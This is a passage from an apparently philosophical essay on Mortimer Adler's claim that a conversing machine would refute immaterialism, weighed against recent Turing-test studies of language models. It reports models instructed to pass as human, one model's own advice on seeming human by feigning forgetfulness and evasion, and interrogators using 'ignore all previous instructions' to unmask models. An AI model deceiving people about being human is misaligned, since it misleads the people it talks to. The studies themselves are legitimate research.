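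Adler's most alarming predictions concern the line between persons and things, and they don't follow directly from a machine passing the test. He imagined a future elite of scientists and technologists who exterminate the less able half of humanity to make room for themselves, and asked what would be wrong with that in principle if humans differed from animals only in degree. But on his own account, a machine that passed would show that humans differ from animals superficially in kind, rather than only in degree. Adler acknowledged that the materialist philosophers Wilfrid Sellars, Michael Scriven and J. J. C. Smart would count a conversing robot as a person, which would preserve the distinction between persons and things. He objected that persons need free will, so this part of his case depends on his account of freedom.

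Hartshorne did not think equality required a difference in kind. A large enough difference of degree can "make all the difference" for a particular purpose. Almost every adult can understand political questions well enough to express a preference, and he thought this was enough for political rights, however much people's abilities differ above that level. We already treat children and adults differently in politics, though there is no sharp natural boundary between them. His argument gives less protection to people below that level, who are among those Adler's imagined elite would threaten first.

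The reviewer in The New York Review of Books agreed with Adler that machines that could converse would force us to reconsider who belongs to the moral community, but complained that he gave too little weight to the capacity for suffering. If Adler had made that capacity the basic condition of membership, he would have had to pay much more attention to animals. The reviewer argued that even on Adler's principles, animals have as strong a claim to membership as human beings with severe mental disabilities or advanced senility.

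Adler had also written that a successful machine would make "the moral aspects of human life" illusory. The reviewer called this extravagant, arguing that if a machine responded to praise and blame as people do, it would be worth reminding it of its duties. This reply is sensible if the point of praise and blame is to influence behaviour. Adler could still object that changing a machine's behaviour does not make it responsible for what it did, and many people would say the same about training a dog.

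Hartshorne was much less willing to admit robots to the moral community. He argued that machines solve our problems and have none of their own, and that to think in the full sense is to care about the answer. He thought we have reason to believe that other animals have feelings because they resemble us in behaviour and in body, including the bodily structures that affect emotion. He did not expect any foreseeable robot to have an emotional life, and concluded that such robots would be instruments with no political rights. His argument challenges Adler's decision to leave feelings out of the test. A machine might have concepts, as Adler defined them, and still lack the feelings that Hartshorne thought give anything a claim on us.

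### The four dogmas

At Aspen, Adler named four dogmas of orthodox Christianity that would have to go if a machine passed:

- Human beings alone on earth are made in God's image, because they have a spiritual part.
- God acts directly in the origin of the human race and of each human individual.
- The human soul can exist apart from the body, which God will later resurrect.
- People are responsible before God because they can choose freely between good and evil.

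He added that a pass would lend support to atheism, because the orthodox idea of God is closely tied to the idea that people are made in his image. Repeated failures would give philosophers a new argument for God's existence, since natural causes could not explain how people came to have an immaterial part. The reviewer noted that Locke had already outlined this argument.

William Van Ornum, a psychologist at Marist College, wrote about the four dogmas for Catholic readers in America magazine in 2010. He had read Adler's book many years earlier, and it had prompted him to write a thesis on computer models of intelligence. Van Ornum said that a computer with full human intelligence would make the dogmas hard to maintain, whereas Adler had said that they would have to be rejected. He found the same ideas at the centre of the Catechism of the Catholic Church, published in the early 1990s, and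 recommended Adler's book as a warning of a possible future challenge.

Van Ornum's milder wording is closer to what the argument supports. If God gave the machine a soul, the first dogma's claim that only human beings have a spiritual part would be false, but the other three dogmas could still be true. If the machine thought by matter alone, believers could still hold all four on the authority of revelation, because a soulless machine does not prove that people have no souls. However, they could no longer use the direct argument to show that people have souls.

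## Have language models met Adler's condition?

By 2026, several experiments had found that people could not reliably tell a language model from a human being. The experiments tested Turing's idea rather than Adler's, but their results fall within the period, 2017 to 2117, in which Adler told his Aspen audience to expect an answer. Whether the models have met his condition depends partly on which of the two standards he stated is applied.

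### Adler's two standards

Adler's conversational test required a machine that learns its language instead of following a complete program. The conversation has to be long, and the interrogator may ask about anything. At the end, the interrogator must do no better than chance at telling the machine from the person. Adler never said how long the conversation must be, and in 1990 he asked only for "a lengthy conversation".

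In the same 1990 chapter, Adler set a much stricter standard, writing that the issue would be settled "beyond all reasonable doubt" if a purely material machine could do everything the human mind can do. A few pages later he proposed conversation as the test, and promised to admit his error if a machine could hold one. These standards differ, because talking well about a subject isn't the same as being good at it, and no single person can do everything that human minds can do. Adler may have thought they were equivalent, since a conversation can turn to any subject.

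### Question N plus one

In 1982 Adler gave what he considered the strongest argument that no machine could ever pass the test. He distinguished inborn fixed responses, such as human reflexes and the elaborate instincts of insects, from inborn abilities that learning has yet to shape. A newborn child, for example, can learn any language but has no tendency to speak one rather than another. Adler thought that programmers could give machines only fixed responses. He argued that however many questions they prepare a machine to answer, the interrogator can ask one more, which the person behind the screen will be able to answer and the machine won't.

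This works well against a machine that looks up its answers, because no table that could be built would cover every sensible message an interrogator might type. In a test of limited length the number of possible messages is finite, so a big enough table could cover them all in principle. But 26 letters and a space can form about 10⁴²⁹ different messages of 300 characters, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those messages are gibberish, but the ones that make sense are still far too many to store.

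A language model has no such table. Its builders start with a network of artificial connections whose strengths are random. They run text through it, and at each point the network estimates which word comes next. A training procedure then adjusts the strengths slightly to make the actual next word more probable. After a vast amount of text, the network can assign sensible probabilities to continuations of new passages. Further training, often using people's ratings of its answers, teaches it to respond to questions. To reply, the model picks a word or part of a word, adds it to the conversation so far, and repeats the process. It will produce some reply to question N plus one, as it did to the first question, and the interrogator has to judge whether the reply is good.

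Immediately after making the argument, Adler said that machines might someday have abilities that learning could shape, although he and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought it highly unlikely. In his 1967 book, he had described the robot he had in mind as working through "flexible and random connections", a phrase that fits an untrained neural network reasonably well.

A defender of Adler could reply that a trained model is still a program. Its connections normally stay fixed while people use it, so the same conversation always gives the same probabilities for the next word. In 1990 Adler counted even random behaviour as predictable if someone had programmed its range. But he objected that no programmer can foresee the interrogator's questions, and a language model's builders don't need to foresee them.

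A better objection is that Adler wanted a machine that learned from its own experience. A language model learns mostly from other people's writing, in quantities no child could read, and nearly all of this learning happens before the conversation starts. So it isn't much like the childlike learner Adler imagined, though it is clearly not the scripted machine he excluded.

### Interrogators against language models

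*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first released in 2025) reports the best-known experiment. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Across 1,023 games, the median length was 4.2 minutes and eight messages.

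Some models received only a short prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that they were human and gave background such as recent news. Others also received the persona of a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the experimenters included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and GPT-4o, an older model, without the persona. They later ran a version with different participants and fifteen-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

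The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
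| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |

With the persona, every model met Adler's requirement that the interrogator do no better than chance. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person about 73% of the time. Reversing all their verdicts would have made them right in about 73% of games, so they were detecting a real difference and misreading it. Jones and Bergen accept that this might look like a failure to be indistinguishable from a person. They answer that people also differ in how human they seem to strangers, so a machine can seem more human than most people do.

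The conversations did little to test conceptual thought. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a news release about the experiment, Bergen said that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and that the models won by making mistakes like a person's. Such mistakes are not evidence that a machine understands what it is talking about, which is what Adler wanted to know.

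A five-minute conversation is hardly lengthy. Researchers often take the figure from Turing, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it comes from his prediction about machines around the year 2000, not his criterion for passing. The fifteen-minute games are better evidence. Their conversations had a median of 22 messages, and interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, also criticised the original five-minute experiment for having the same people play interrogator and witness in turn, which might have confused them, and for offering no bonus for a correct answer. In their own five-minute test, each participant had one role and had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, and both humans received a bonus if the interrogator identified the machine. Interrogators identified it in 27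 of 29 games when the model had no persona and in 22 of 31 when it had one. In a two-minute test with a single chat window, they identified the same model with its persona in 18 of 41 games.

The format clearly matters, but the model was Llama 3.2 1B, which is much smaller than those Jones and Bergen tested. Rahimov and colleagues acknowledge that stronger systems might do better. They also describe an experiment by Temtsin and colleagues with no time limit, in which people identified GPT-4 Turbo, also an older model, 97% of the time.

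Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, with no time limit. They ran 36 games in Finnish, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes. They predicted that the judges would beat chance, because Finnish makes up little of the text used to train language models. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Of the 23 judgements that cited it, 15 were wrong and two were right.

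Despite the length of these games, judges asked only about five questions on average, because everyone acted as judge and respondent at once. The sample is also so small that judges might be able to spot the model 60% of the time without the study detecting it.

The Finnish experiment helps address the worry that experimenters who write persona prompts deserve some of the credit for the model's performance. Adler had excluded programmed computers for much the same reason. Bergen suggested that models can seem human but may be less able to work out what that requires. Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own prompt, and it gave sensible advice, such as forgetting details, being evasive now and then, and avoiding lists and textbook structure. They added only an instruction to match the length of the other person's answer.

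### What counts as passing

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, William Rapaport (2026) proposes asking whether a system has consistently passed many Turing-like tests before many judges. He thinks there is no single Turing test for language models to pass. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. In friendly conversation, an ordinary person chats with the machine and takes it for intelligent, implicitly comparing it with other ordinary people. In aggressive probing, an AI expert looks for weaknesses and compares the machine with an ideally intelligent human. Today's models pass the friendly test and fail the aggressive one, which helps explain why informed people disagree about whether they have passed.

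Adler's test falls between friendly conversation and a test that requires experts or ideal humans. His interrogator is trying to catch the machine, so friendly conversation is too easy. But he assumed only that the interrogator and the hidden people were equally intelligent, and said nothing about experts or ideal humans. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were also trying to catch the machine, though few of them tried very hard. The most accurate were those who typed nonsense or told the hidden participant to ignore all previous instructions. Jones and Bergen say that tests lasting an hour or more, and tests with expert interrogators, are still worth running.

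Rapaport thinks that whether a model really is intelligent matters less than whether we take it to be. But Adler's conditional requires a machine that actually has concepts, so people getting used to treating chatbots as thinkers would not show anything about what matter can do.

Adler's wording was sometimes easier to satisfy than any of these tests. In 1990 he promised to admit error if a machine was only "able to engage in conversation with a human being". GPT-4o without a persona fooled few interrogators, but it could discuss almost any subject. An interrogator who catches a machine because it knows too much has found no gap in its understanding. In Jones and Bergen's games, some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who chose the witness who didn't know something as the human. Adler's rule that a robot that fails the test lacks conceptual thought makes little sense when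 ignorance helps a witness pass.

### Everything the human mind can do

Language models don't meet Adler's stricter standard, but many of their failures are not the ones his theory predicts. In 1990 Adler already credited computers with calculation and "all forms of logical reasoning". He thought they lacked flights of fancy and insights that didn't come from prior logical thinking. Mathematical proof is a fair test of this, because logic is enough to check a proof but not to choose which proof to attempt. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires full proofs.

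Models still make many mistakes about what is in a picture. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks, and attributed 53% to misperceiving what was in the picture, 41% to missing what the picture implied, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. A visual test is bound to turn up visual errors, but 5% is still low. On the counting tasks in *HumanSightBench* (2026), no model scored above 27.5%. But in *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of one set of spatial questions, though people beat all the base models on another set.

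According to Adler's theory, the brain alone accounts for perception, so seeing should be easier for machines than abstract thought. A machine that can solve Olympiad problems but often miscounts the objects in a picture has the opposite strengths from those the theory predicts.

Adler held that recognising a single shape as a triangle already requires the concept of a triangle, so he could have replied that some visual mistakes might be failures of understanding. But people with poor eyesight also misidentify what is in front of them, and we don't conclude that they lack concepts. Anyone using the visual errors as evidence for immaterialism would have to show that the models fail even when they have taken in the relevant details.

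The stricter standard would also keep the test from ever producing the decisive answer Adler wanted. "Everything" has no end, so an immaterialist can always point to one more thing that machines can't yet do.

### Adler and *Magnifica Humanitas*

Writers on chatbots seldom mention Adler. An exception is the essay *The Machine and the Soul* (2026), which imagines how Adler and the Trappist monk Thomas Merton would have responded to *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical on artificial intelligence that Pope Leo XIV released on 25 May 2026. In the essay, both men agree with the Pope, but Merton wants more about contemplative prayer, and Adler wants a proof of Leo's claim that AI systems "do not understand what they produce". Adler recommends the argument of Aristotle and Aquinas that understanding means abstracting universal concepts from experience.

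VoegelinView's *A Tale of Two Buildings and Two Types of 'Intelligence'* quotes a passage from the encyclical that might dissatisfy an admirer of Adler. In it, Pope Leo says that artificial intelligences have no experiences or body, feel neither joy nor pain, do not mature through relationships, and have no moral conscience. Adler would have agreed with most of this, but he thought a machine's lack of feelings had no bearing on the test. Animals have bodies and feel pain too, so lacking them separates machines from dogs as much as from people. The Pope comes closer to Adler's concerns when he denies that AI can "grasp the ultimate meaning of situations", but he asserts this without arguing for it.

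The essay gives only half of Adler's position because it leaves out the conversational test. It says that many people feel their AI assistant understands them, and that Adler's arguments can explain why this feeling is misleading. But in 1967 Adler accepted the same evidence from robots as from people, so he would have had to take conversations with these assistants more seriously. The essay also expects a careful version of the proof to persuade people who are impressed by chatbots, whereas Adler doubted that the proof would persuade such people when he turned to an experiment.

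### Three answers

If language models have met the condition and Adler's conditional is true, then human beings differ from other things only superficially in kind, and the direct argument is unsound. Anyone who concludes this must accept that short conversations, mostly small talk with amateurs, are enough to reveal conceptual thought. They must also infer that people think by matter alone because a machine does, although the machine may work quite differently from a brain. Finally, they must decide whether chatbots are persons and, if not, what else a person needs.

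Others can agree that the models have passed but reject the conditional. Searle's followers and most of the Thomists discussed earlier would say that a machine can converse without understanding. A believer could say that God has given the machine a soul, though few would want to say this of a commercial chatbot. Immaterialists lose more by rejecting the conditional than materialists, who lose little because they can look for evidence in the brain. Immaterialists can no longer claim that decades of failed chatbots supported their view, as Adler hoped, and must rely on the direct argument or on other evidence. They also need to explain why fluent speech shows that people have concepts if it doesn't show that a machine has them.

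The remaining answer is that no model has passed yet. This is easy to defend on the stricter standard, and still possible on the conversational one, since nobody has reported a large test with expert interrogators and hours of questioning. Its defenders have to give up the generous wording of Adler's promise, which a machine could satisfy just by holding a conversation. They also have to say what would change their minds. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books warned in 1968 that immaterialists could always dispute a pass, and critics who ask for a longer test only after each success are doing what the reviewer described. They can avoid this by setting the length of the conversation, the choice of interrogators and the passing score before the next test begins.
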